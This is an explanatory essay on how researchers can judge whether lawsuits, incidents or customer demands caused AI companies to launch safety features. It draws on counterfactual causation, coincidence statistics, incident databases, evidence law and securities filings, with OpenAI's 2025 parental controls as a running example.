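# Attributing AI safety features to incidents, lawsuits and customer demands

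## What does it mean to say that a lawsuit, an incident or a customer caused a safety feature?

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced parental controls for its chatbot, ChatGPT. A week earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself had sued the company for wrongful death. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) covered the announcement and the suit in one story, and it is natural to infer that the suit caused the controls. That could mean that ChatGPT would never have had parental controls without the suit, or that OpenAI would have released them anyway, but later, in a weaker form, or with less publicity. These are different claims, and evidence for one can count against another. For example, a plan made before the suit to release the controls later than OpenAI did would suggest that the suit sped up their release but was not the reason they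 existed.

Attribution is the claim that a specific trigger caused a safety feature to exist or to appear when it did. A safety feature is a change to an AI product that aims to reduce harm, such as an age limit, a crisis alert, a block on some kinds of content or a control over what happens to a customer's data. A trigger is the dated event that supposedly caused the change. It may be an incident (an event in which an AI system contributed to harm), a lawsuit or a customer's demand. Commercial pressure is the loss of money, customers or reputation that a company expects the trigger to bring. A company that checks ages because it fears a jury or a bad headline is responding to commercial pressure, whereas one that does so because a statute requires it is complying with the law. The two overlap when a court order or settlement obliges a company to change its product, because a private suit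 has then created a legal duty.

### How a trigger becomes pressure

Incidents lead companies to add safety features mainly by damaging their reputations. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give examples from older industries. After seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules in 1982, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%, and it had recovered only to 24% after the maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and handed out coupons. Audi's American sales dropped by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, although the cars may have had no mechanical fault. The Audi case shows that buyers respond to what they believe about a danger, so a company has a reason to add features that reassure buyers, even if other features would reduce the danger more.

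Market pressure is weak where buyers cannot see the harm. Polinsky and Shavell expect little market response when injuries are rare, slow to appear, hard to trace or concealed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly argues that AI companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. Reputation can also attach to a whole industry, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal analysis of insurance for advanced AI, describes how a careless firm can then benefit from the good reputation of careful ones. A death involving one company's chatbot may also frighten a rival's customers. Economists call this kind of effect, on companies other than the one directly involved, a spillover.

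Fear of accidents does not always lead to more safety work. According to a VoxEU column on accidents with medical scanners, a heightened sense of risk can shrink the market for a product and so discourage research on it, or it can make buyers willing to pay more for a safer version. The net effect depends on which of these is stronger.

Lawsuits add expected damages and legal costs. Suppose a company expects one more suit of a certain kind, with a 10% chance of losing $50 million and $3 million in fees either way. The expected cost is $8 million, so a feature that halves the chance of such a suit is worth $4 million to the company, apart from any effect on customer demand. The feature does not undo the harm behind a suit already filed. If that suit causes the launch, it does so mostly by changing what the company expects from later suits, or because launching the feature would improve the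 company's position in settlement talks.

Damages matter most when the people harmed can't put market pressure on the company. Someone attacked by a chatbot user, for example, may have no subscription to cancel. Polinsky and Shavell therefore find a stronger case for liability to strangers than for liability to customers. For customers, they credit liability only with the safety it adds to what market forces and regulation would have produced anyway.

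Customers can press a company to add a safety feature by refusing to buy a product without it, even if there has been no accident or lawsuit. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, well-informed buyers will pay $25 more for a chainsaw with a guard that saves them $100 in accident losses, so the maker fits the guard. Because the guard makes the chainsaw a better product, it is hard to separate commercial pressure from ordinary product development.

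*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) lists fines, compensation, lost market share and legal costs among the consequences of AI incidents for companies. Stronger evidence comes from *Whose Risks Count?*, in which Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. They conclude that harms tend to enter the filings when they expose a company to lawsuits, fines or lost revenue. However, they observed the warnings, not the costs themselves, and their sample excludes privately held companies such as OpenAI. Amazon and Apple rarely disclosed the type of risk behind their incidents, perhaps because the companies are so large that no single incident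 would worry an investor.

### Four things a trigger can change

Each of these mechanisms supplies a motive. Whether the motive made a difference depends on the counterfactual, which is what the company would have done without the trigger. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces how he revised it. In the theory's simplest form, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. In Lewis's later version, the dependence also covers timing and manner, so that whether, when and how one event happens depends on whether, when and how the other does.

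A lawsuit, an incident or a customer may affect whether a safety feature exists, when it arrives, what form it takes and whether the company announces it publicly. The last effect is included because companies choose when to talk about their plans. In an invented example, a company plans to release a crisis alert in March 2027, but a family sues in August 2026 and the company releases the alert that October.

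| | With the suit | Without the suit |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The alert exists | The alert exists |
| Timing | October 2026 | March 2027 |
| Form | Notifies a parent and shows a helpline number | Shows a helpline number |
| Announcement | A public statement in September | A line in the release notes |

The suit caused the crisis alert to arrive five months earlier, but it did not cause the alert to exist, since the alert would have arrived anyway. Those five months could matter enormously to a user in crisis in December 2026. They make no difference to a user in 2028, though the notice to parents still might. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives an example with the same structure, in which December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. Bennett holds that it is common sense to call the rain a cause of the delay but not of the fire.

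The right-hand column is hard to fill in because a plan is only evidence of what would have happened without the suit. Software gets delayed, and managers cancel projects. If the alert had a one-in-three chance of being cancelled before March, the suit raised its chance of existing from two-thirds to one, so the suit had some effect on whether the alert exists after all. Lewis covered such cases by counting an event as a cause when the effect would have been much less likely without it.

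If a state law would also have required the alert from January 1, 2027, the suit brought the launch forward by three months instead of five. The suit could still have caused the October launch. In Lewis's example, one assassin shoots a dictator, while a second, who would otherwise have fired, holds back on seeing the first pull the trigger. The first assassin killed the dictator, even though the dictator would have died either way. Similarly, evidence that the company would have added the alert anyway can refute the claim that the alert would not exist without the suit, without refuting the claim that the suit set off the October launch.

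Announcement is the easiest of the four to overlook. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day that, as Quartz reported, the parents filed their suit. The company wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that recent "heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so now. This explains the timing of the disclosure but leaves open whether any engineer's schedule changed. The parental controls did not reach users until September 29.

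### One launch and many launches

We can ask whether lawsuits in general make AI companies launch more safety features, or whether a particular suit produced a particular feature. American courts face the same two kinds of question when someone blames a drug or a chemical for an illness. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, written for judges, call them general causation (can the agent cause the disease?) and specific causation (did it cause the disease in this person?).

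Even a good answer to the general question would not settle the single case. The statisticians Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013) show why in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*. In their example, a large randomized trial finds that 30% of headaches go away within half an hour with aspirin and 12% without. Ann took aspirin and her headache went away. Even a perfect trial can show only that the probability that the aspirin caused her recovery is between 60% and 100%.

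Suppose that, of 100 comparable companies, 30 would launch a safety feature within six months if sued, and 12 would if not sued. If all 100 are sued, at most 12 of the 30 launches would have happened anyway, so the suits caused at least 18 of them, or 60%. But the suits could have caused all 30 if the 12 companies that would launch without a suit are not among those 30. Their lawyers might freeze the project once a suit arrives, for fear that a new safeguard will look like an admission. The totals are the same in both cases, and nobody can observe one company both sued and unsued, so no amount of data on totals can show how many of the launches the suits caused.

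If suits less than doubled the rate of launches, the lower limit on the probability that the suit caused the launch would fall below 50%. Dawid and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the suit probably did not cause the launch, because the true probability could still be above 50%. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) shows formally that knowing an average effect is not enough to settle a single case, though information about the steps between cause and effect can sometimes narrow the range of possible probabilities.

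Conversely, even if an internal memo proved that one company built a feature because of a lawsuit, it wouldn't show how often lawsuits lead to launches, since other companies may have ignored their suits or frozen their projects. The two questions need different evidence. A dated product plan is strong evidence about the single case but hardly helps in estimating the general rate. That calls for a comparison of many companies, which in turn would reveal very little about why any one of them built a feature.

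### Confounders and mediators

Triggers rarely come alone. Suppose a teenager dies after long conversations with a chatbot. The arrows below mean "may lead to".

- incident → news coverage → feature
- incident → lawsuit → feature
- incident → bill in a legislature → feature
- incident → lawsuit → bill → feature

Estimating the lawsuit's effect requires treating the incident as a confounder, something that influences both the trigger and the launch and so can make them look causally linked. The death led to both the suit and news coverage, and the coverage might have led the company to act even if the parents had never sued. Lewis's rule for such cases is to hold the past fixed until just before the event that one imagines away. Here, the teenager still dies and reporters still call the company, but the parents don't sue. It is also legitimate to ask what would have happened without the death,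 but the answer is different and the estimated effect is usually larger. Dawid and colleagues note that the choice of comparison can be a matter of policy as much as of science, so anyone who attributes a feature to an event should specify which event they are imagining away.

A mediator is a step through which a cause acts. In the last line of the diagram, the bill is a mediator between the lawsuit and the feature. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* says the current wave of chatbot suits could act through legislation, by increasing pressure on Congress to pass safety standards, or directly, through rulings that force companies to tighten safeguards. If a suit leads to a law and the law leads to an age limit, then the suit and the law both caused the limit. The two explanations conflict only if the bill would have passed without the suit.

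To estimate a lawsuit's full effect, an analyst has to adjust for confounders but not for mediators. If the analyst ignores news coverage, a confounder, the lawsuit will get credit for the coverage's effects. Comparing only companies under the same new law, to set regulation aside, would leave out any effect the lawsuit had by helping to pass that law, which is a mediator. An event's role also depends on the question being asked. The lawsuit is itself a mediator when the analyst is estimating the effect of the death.

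ChatGPT's growth is a confounder that the diagram leaves out. OpenAI opened its August 2025 post by describing that growth, and wrote that at such a scale it sometimes encounters people in serious distress. More teenage users mean more tragedies and lawsuits, and also more families who would value parental settings. Lawsuits and safety-feature launches could therefore rise together even if no company ever responded to a suit.

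### Why the cause matters for safety research

The number of safety features launched is a poor measure of whether safety research is reaching products if pressure produced the launches, partly because a company may drop those features once the pressure eases. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that companies may lower safeguards that conflict with profit. They point out that Meta allowed more explicit romantic role-play with its bots even after families had sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over self-harm among teenagers. In that example, Meta loosened a safeguard despite pressure on a rival, rather than removing one it had added after a suit. Allmendinger and colleagues describe four incidents closer to that pattern, in which companies stopped disclosing the relevant risk after lawsuits had settled, though a warning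 in a filing is very different from a product feature. Their material also includes a case suggesting that the caution a suit creates can outlast it, since Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved its $650 million privacy settlement.

Adoption under pressure is also weak evidence of technical merit. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised both the parental controls and a system to route conversations that show signs of acute distress to models that reason longer before answering. OpenAI trains those models with deliberative alignment, a research method that makes them follow safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. The parental controls, which link a parent's account to a teenager's, need only ordinary software. If the lawsuit hastened both, their shared date would show how urgently the company wanted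 to act, but the case for deliberative alignment would still rest on the tests. Pressure may even move product work away from what the laboratories study. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of papers from five leading AI companies dealt with high-stakes deployment issues such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use.

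## What can a timeline of incidents and releases show?

A timeline lists incidents, lawsuits, customer demands and feature releases in date order. It can rule out some attributions, since a lawsuit cannot explain a feature that users already had before it was filed. Confirming an attribution is much harder, because a company that releases safety features every few weeks will release some soon after a lawsuit whether or not it is responding to it.

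### Building the timeline

The first step is to list every trigger of the chosen kind over a fixed period, including those that no launch followed. Incidents can come from public databases and lawsuits from court dockets. In 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified five collections of AI incidents, of which the AI Litigation Database is the obvious one to check against the dockets. Launches come from release notes, company blogs and help pages. The list of launches should include every safety feature, even those that nobody has connected to an incident, because they show how often the company launches features anyway.

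Every entry needs a date, and most have several possible ones. A trigger could be dated to the day of the harm, the first public report or the filing of a lawsuit. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date under which a database listed the incident, the listed date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of these incidents it was at least 485 days later. A company can't respond to a harm it hasn't heard of, so the date of the harm is often a poor starting point for measuring how long the company took to respond.

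Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to date an incident by the day of the harmful event where they can establish it, and to use the date of a filing or first report only where they can't. Editors attach a later lawsuit to the original incident instead of opening a new record, so anyone studying the effect of lawsuits has to get the filing dates elsewhere.

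Launches have an announcement date, a rollout date and, for features such as age limits, a date when enforcement begins. With a 14-day limit on the gap between an event and a launch, the announcement of OpenAI's parental controls counts as following the parents' suit, but the rollout, 34 days after the suit, does not. The announcement date is the right one for a claim about publicity, and the rollout date is the right one for a claim that users got the feature sooner.

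The window is the longest gap between trigger and launch that will count as a match. The researcher should set it before looking at the launches, ideally in writing. Someone who tries five independent windows, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 23% chance of at least one.

### How often a launch follows a trigger by chance

Imagine that launches arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per day, and have nothing to do with any trigger. Cut a window of w days into n short slices. The chance of a launch in any one slice is about λw/n, so the chance that every slice is empty is (1 − λw/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λw) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one launch in the window is therefore

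1 − e^(−λw)

With two launches per 30 days, λ is 1/15. For a 14-day window, λw is 0.93 and the chance is about 61%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates and windows.

| Launch rate | 7-day window | 14-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 90 days | 7% | 14% | 28% |
| One per 30 days | 21% | 37% | 63% |
| Two per 30 days | 37% | 61% | 86% |

At two launches a month, a launch would have to come within about 18 hours after a lawsuit for the chance of a coincidence to fall to 5%. *A Coincidence Null Test for Poisson-Distributed Events* (2020) doubles the exponent when the search covers the time both before and after a date, which raises the 61% chance of a coincidence to 85%.

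As the table also shows, a timeline is more informative if it counts only features that address the harm in question. If a company launches a feature for teenagers once every 90 days, the chance that one follows a teenager's death within two weeks is 14%, compared with 61% when all features are counted. But the researcher has to decide in advance which features are relevant, since almost any safeguard can seem relevant to a tragedy afterwards.

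Several triggers that were each followed by a launch are better evidence than one, though not by as much as one might expect. If a company with two launches a month faces ten lawsuits, about six will be followed by a launch within 14 days by chance. There is about an 18% chance that eight or more will be, and less than a 1% chance that all ten will. An article that described only the suits followed by launches would therefore have about six examples, even if the company had ignored every suit. These figures assume that the 14-day windows don't overlap. When suits come in quick succession, one launch can match several of them, so the matches are not independent.

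It helps to calculate two rates from a timeline. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2015) defines the trigger coincidence rate as the share of triggers that an event follows, and the precursor coincidence rate as the share of events that a trigger precedes. For example, a company might face four lawsuits and launch 48 safety features in two years. If a launch follows each lawsuit within 14 days, the trigger rate is 100%, but this would happen by chance about 13% of the time. If only six of the 48 launches fall in those windows, the precursor rate is 12.5%, and the lawsuits don't explain most of the company's safety work.

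A high precursor rate can be equally uninformative. Allmendinger and colleagues found that in 98% of cases where companies began to disclose a type of AI risk in their securities filings, another company had had an incident of that type within the previous year. They did not conclude that companies were learning from one another's incidents, because such incidents are so common that one would precede almost any disclosure. Only 6% of the disclosures followed an incident at the disclosing company itself.

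### Shuffling the dates

The formula assumes that launches arrive independently and at a steady rate. Real launches come in bursts, for instance when a company bundles several into one release. A shuffled-date test replaces the formula with simulation, which makes it easier to relax these assumptions. Siegmund, Siegmund and Donner (2016), in *CoinCalc*, a software package for the purpose, set it out roughly as follows:

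1. Count the matches in the real data.
2. Keep the number of triggers and launches, but give each a random date within the period.
3. Count the matches again, and repeat 1,000 times or so.
4. Find the share of random timelines with at least as many matches as the real one. If it is very small, chance is a poor explanation.

Their package can also build each random timeline from the gaps between the real events, which keeps a bursty series bursty. This method requires a good number of events. With only a handful of launches, it is simpler to shift the whole series along the calendar by a random number of days, which leaves almost every gap unchanged.

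Donges and colleagues ran the basic test on 3,468 floods and 1,152 epidemics between 1950 and 2009. About 20% of epidemics came within a month after a flood in the same country, and about 7% of floods were followed by an epidemic within a month. Both rates were higher than random dates would produce. The excess disappeared for windows longer than three months and came back at around a year. They warn that the rainy season could explain the second peak, because it brings both floods and disease every year even where one did not cause the other. Product calendars could have the same effect if a company updates its settings for teenagers every August and newspapers run stories about teenagers and chatbots as the school year begins.

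Growth causes a similar problem. Suppose a company had four launches and one lawsuit in its first year, then 44 launches and nine lawsuits in its second. Shuffling the dates across both years would match about six of the ten suits with a launch in the next 14 days. But nine of the suits came in the second year, when any given day had an 82% chance of being followed by a launch within two weeks, so we should expect between seven and eight matches by chance. Shuffling dates only within each year removes most of this error. It doesn't correct for a shared cause that works over weeks, such as a wave of news coverage that prompts both suits and launches.

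### Looking for a change in trend

In an interrupted time series, the researcher counts launches per month, fits the trend before the trigger, and extends it to estimate how many launches there would have been without the trigger. This method doesn't require pairing events. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates it on Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. In 59 months of hospital records, admissions for acute coronary events were about 11% lower after the ban than the model predicted for the same period without a ban.

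The standard equation, as Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) later corrected it, is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

Y is the number of launches in a month, T is the month, T₀ is the month of the trigger, and X is 0 before the trigger and 1 after it. β₁ is the trend before the trigger, β₂ is the jump at the trigger, and β₃ is the change in trend after it. The original tutorial multiplied X by T instead of T − T₀, so its β₂ doesn't measure the jump at the trigger.

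Researchers have to decide beforehand whether they expect a jump, a new slope or a delayed effect, because picking the best-fitting shape afterwards can make random variation look like an effect. A model that allows only for a permanent jump could completely miss acceleration, where a company releases features earlier than planned. If a lawsuit makes a company move six launches from the second half of a year to the first, the count rises and then falls below trend, while the yearly total stays the same.

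The main obstacle is the small number of launches. The Italian data had at least 600 admissions in every month. A company that averages two safety launches a month should have about 12 in six months, but chance alone will put the count between 6 and 19 about 95% of the time. Even if a lawsuit raised the rate by half, to 18 launches in six months, the increase might go unnoticed.

The method accounts well for slow changes such as steady growth in users, since these are part of the trend. But it can't easily separate the effect of an event from that of anything else that happens in the same month, such as a new bill or a major product release. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest adding a control outcome that the event should not affect. Here, that could be the number of launches unrelated to safety. If those rise as much as safety launches after a lawsuit, the company was probably releasing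 more software of every kind.

### Early warnings and long projects

All these methods measure from a public date, but the company may have known about the complaint much earlier. A lawyer may have written to it before filing, a reporter may have asked for comment, or its own staff may have found the conversation. A feature released a week before the filing could therefore be a response to the dispute, but an analyst whose window starts on the filing date would count it as unprompted. Extending the window backwards would catch the feature but also let in many more coincidences. It is better to find out when the company learned of the complaint, which usually takes internal documents.

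A very short gap between a lawsuit and a feature's release is evidence against the claim that the feature would not exist without the suit, even though short gaps seem the most persuasive. If a feature takes six months to build, a lawsuit filed nine days before its release cannot have started the work. The suit may still have hurried the final steps or prompted the announcement.

To test that claim, the window should open only after the shortest plausible development time. Siegmund and colleagues' software allows for such a lag. But if the company launches two features a month, a realistic window, say from three to six months after the suit, will contain at least one launch 99.8% of the time, so finding one there is almost no evidence for the claim. For a kind of feature that the company launches once a year, the figure is 22%. Timing can therefore lend some support to the claim that a suit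 led the company to build a rare kind of feature, but almost none if that kind is common.

### What the incident databases contain

Most of the triggers in such work come from three databases. The AI Incident Database takes reports from the public, which editors review and group into incidents. Human curators also maintain the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC). The third is a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and uses language models to pick out the relevant ones.

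| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Alleged harm and near harm | Incidents and controversies, including potential harm | Harm, and hazards that could plausibly lead to harm |
| Who selects | Editors | Curators | Language models |
| Difficulty for a timeline | Lawsuits have no record of their own | Some dates give only the month or year | Later coverage may appear as a new event |

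The OECD monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, so it may record a death in March and a lawsuit over it in August as two events, while the AI Incident Database would record one. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the OECD monitor with two hand-curated databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. The OECD monitor supplied 6,129 of these and the hand-curated databases 2,872. They linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, so almost any OpenAI launch will follow a recent incident.

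None of these collections is a fair sample. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. If 70% of cases passed each filter, only 12% would enter the database. One of the paper's examples of an incident likely to get through is a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. If a company's reaction helps an incident get into the database, the database will overrepresent incidents that companies reacted to, and triggers will look more effective than they are.

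*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, finds that incident records capture sudden, legally visible events more readily than slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot. The study did not record which company provided each system, so its data cannot be matched with launches as they stand. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts press coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention while others fade or come and go. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that more public attention to AI produces more recorded incidents, though it suggests that growing underreporting of routine incidents outweighs this effect. A surge of coverage can therefore add incidents to the timeline and also put pressure on companies to launch safety features.

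Recent work on incident records has mostly added detail about failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), for example, requires each record to describe how an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) went wrong, which would help researchers judge whether a later feature addressed the same fault. There seems to be no comparable database of safety launches, so researchers must rely on what companies choose to publish. If companies publicise minor safeguards after lawsuits but release them silently at other times, published launches will cluster after lawsuits even though the lawsuits changed only the publicity.

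### Company responses in the AI Incident Database

Since 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors have tried to record what companies do after an incident by tagging reports that contain a public response from the system's developer or deployer. For *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025 and sorted the incidents by developer, deployer and harmed party. They then read the 638 reports attached to the 48 incidents with a tagged response.

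Of 163 tagged reports, only five were what the editors had been looking for, which was official responses volunteered by a developer or deployer. The others recorded reactions from victims, parents and lawmakers, or remarks that companies had made to journalists and regulators. The official responses included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release, and a report on a security robot that had run into a toddler. In them, the companies expressed an intention to improve but did not explain what they would do differently. The tags therefore cannot replace a list of launches.

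Companies were no more likely to respond when it was clear who was responsible. One organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. That share is 16 incidents, compared with about 22 if responses were equally likely for all incidents, and a gap like this would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of the incidents with responses, but those responses came from people other than the developer or deployer. For example, after reports of fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school, editors tagged 21 responses, and lawmakers promised new legislation.

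Richards and colleagues found that who was harmed and what the law covered mattered more. In seven incidents with responses, a company's own system had harmed its users. In three of them, legislators used existing trade and data laws to hold the company to account. In the other four, the response was mostly limited, ranging from a statement to the temporary removal of a feature. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay offended users, but opened an inquiry within a month when it had harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues found no response from large companies to incidents in which other businesses had deployed their language models. They call the evidence about organisations tentative, and all these comparisons rest on a handful of cases.

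Atherton and McGregor's guide now defines a response more broadly, as a concrete action that anyone takes because of an incident, including regulation and litigation. A lawsuit that a timeline treats as a trigger is therefore a response in the database. An editor who tags a new safety feature as a response has already decided that the incident caused it, so a researcher who counts these tags is counting the editors' attributions.

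## How far can company statements and internal documents be trusted?

The people who decided to launch a safety feature may have explained their reasons, in public or to one another, whereas dates can't show why the company launched it. How far to believe these explanations depends partly on what the company would risk by misleading its audience. The table starts with the sources where that risk is lowest.

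| Source | What misleading could cost the company | Likely slant |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Criticism, or legal trouble if it misdescribes the product | The feature was planned all along, or customers inspired it |
| Press interview | The same, with a reporter who can check | A tidier story than what happened |
| Securities filing | Fines and suits by investors | Broad warnings, few actual events |
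| Sworn testimony | A perjury prosecution or a lost case | Narrow answers and lapses of memory |
| Internal document from before the dispute | Staff who act on false information | The writer's own case for a budget or a decision |

A defendant has good reason to say that work on a feature was already under way, because this suggests that it would have acted without a death. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the company will remain focused on improving its technology "independent of any litigation". A defendant could write that whether or not the suits had changed its plans, so it is hardly evidence either way. A company that sells software to other businesses has reason to credit a customer with a new data control, even if its engineers had begun the work before anyone asked, because this shows other buyers that it listens. Statements that go against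 these incentives deserve more weight, such as a defendant's admission that a suit moved a launch date.

Lying about a product is also riskier than lying about a motive. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation*, the US Federal Trade Commission has pursued companies for deceptive or unsubstantiated claims about AI. An investigator can test whether a crisis alert works much more easily than disprove a company's account of why it built one. Interviews are slightly better evidence of a company's motives than blog posts, since a reporter can ask a follow-up question or find a former employee who remembers things differently.

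Companies face heavier penalties for false statements in securities filings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of annual reports, notes that false or incomplete filings can lead to enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), private suits or criminal charges. According to the same study, the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2024 and obtained $8.2 billion in financial remedies. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million for misleading investors about the risk that others would misuse its users' data. Allmendinger and colleagues cite that case in warning that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. But companies have to tell investors about risks, and few investors need to know why a company added parental controls to a chatbot, so filings may not give the reason.

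Witnesses can be prosecuted for lying under oath, and opposing lawyers can confront them with their own emails. However, lawyers prepare witnesses carefully, and a witness can safely answer "I don't recall" when asked about a meeting two years ago. An engineer may also testify truthfully that nobody mentioned the lawsuit, without knowing what the general counsel told the chief executive.

Internal documents are the most trustworthy of these sources, even though the law rarely punishes a misleading one, because people wrote them to get work done. Colleagues who believed a false schedule would have planned around it. But an engineer who wants more staff for a crisis alert has a reason to exaggerate the danger of lawsuits, and a manager who wants to delay the alert has a reason to play down that danger. Once a dispute begins, employees know that a court may read their messages, and they may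 move sensitive discussions to the phone. The most useful documents are therefore often routine ones, such as release schedules and budget requests from before the company knew of the complaint.

### What a company risks by admitting its reasons

When a company adds a safeguard after an injury, US courts often won't let the injured person use it as evidence that the old product was unsafe, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. The federal rule, set out in Justia's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, bars using a later measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. A court may admit the evidence for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing that the precaution was feasible, if that is disputed.

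Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code covers only negligence and culpable conduct. The leading case on its limits is the Supreme Court of California's *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). In 1964, Darrell Ault was riding in an International Harvester Scout when it fell 500 feet into a canyon. Ault blamed its aluminium gear box. The jury heard that the manufacturer had switched to iron three years after the accident, and awarded him $700,000. The court upheld the verdict, holding that section 1151 does not apply to claims of strict liability, under which a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

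The majority reasoned that a mass producer would not risk innumerable further lawsuits and harm to its public image by leaving a defect in place just to keep evidence of a repair from a jury. They assumed that commercial pressure leads companies to make their products safer, and supported this with a law review note rather than data. Justice Clark's dissent is more useful for studying attribution because it points out that companies also change products to cut costs, raise efficiency or increase sales, and that car makers introduce hundreds of changes every year.

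Federal law has since moved the other way. Stephenson's *Alone and Out of Excuses* recounts that the federal rules committee decided in 1993 to resolve a disagreement among appeals courts over product cases. A 1997 amendment then extended Rule 407 to product defect claims. California's Section 1151 still referred only to negligence and culpable conduct in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*.

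These rules make it riskier for an AI company to explain a new safety feature than to launch it. In a federal product case, a plaintiff usually can't use a chatbot's new age limit to prove that the earlier version was defective. But the federal rule doesn't define a "measure", so a blog post conceding that the old safeguards had failed might count as an admission rather than a measure. In a strict liability case in a California court, the jury may learn about the age limit itself if the court treats the chatbot as a product, which gives the company another reason to describe the feature as an ordinary improvement. A company's failure to credit a lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that the lawsuit had no influence.

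Claiming that a safeguard was already planned or under way before a user died carries risks too, because it implies that the company knew of the danger and could have acted sooner. According to the committee notes in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), Rule 407 doesn't exclude evidence of measures taken before the injury. Saying that work began between the death and the lawsuit is safer for a defendant. A defendant who dates the work to before the death accepts some legal risk, which makes the claim a little more believable.

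These rules all concern what a jury may hear. During discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, a plaintiff can often obtain messages about a later fix even if no jury will see them.

### What companies tell investors after an incident

Researchers can use securities filings to check how often companies acknowledge actual incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the 9,001 incidents in their collection with 18,229 filings by 328 companies, using language models to sort both into the same 24 types of risk. They had filings from before and after the event for 1,901 of the incidents.

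| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Matching disclosures to incidents by type of risk favours the companies, since a general warning that AI may produce false information counts as disclosure. Where a company had disclosed the risk both before and after an incident, it left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and reworded it without adding anything about that risk in another 44%. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents (about 1%) were followed by a revision specific to the incident, and companies themselves reported only 33 (under 2%). Tesla named its Full Self-Driving feature in a filing after a fatal crash. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

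Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, looked for individual incidents in company filings and found a similar pattern. They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies, then searched each company's filings for the following 12 months. Companies specifically disclosed four of the incidents (1.3%) and reported a related legal consequence of three more. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and the language matched both in only 84 of those cases. To check the search, they read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents with no substantive disclosure and found nothing it had missed. The two studies are not independent, because both draw on the AI Incident Database and many of the incidents involve the same large companies.

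The few disclosures mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car unit. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors led to a substantive disclosure.

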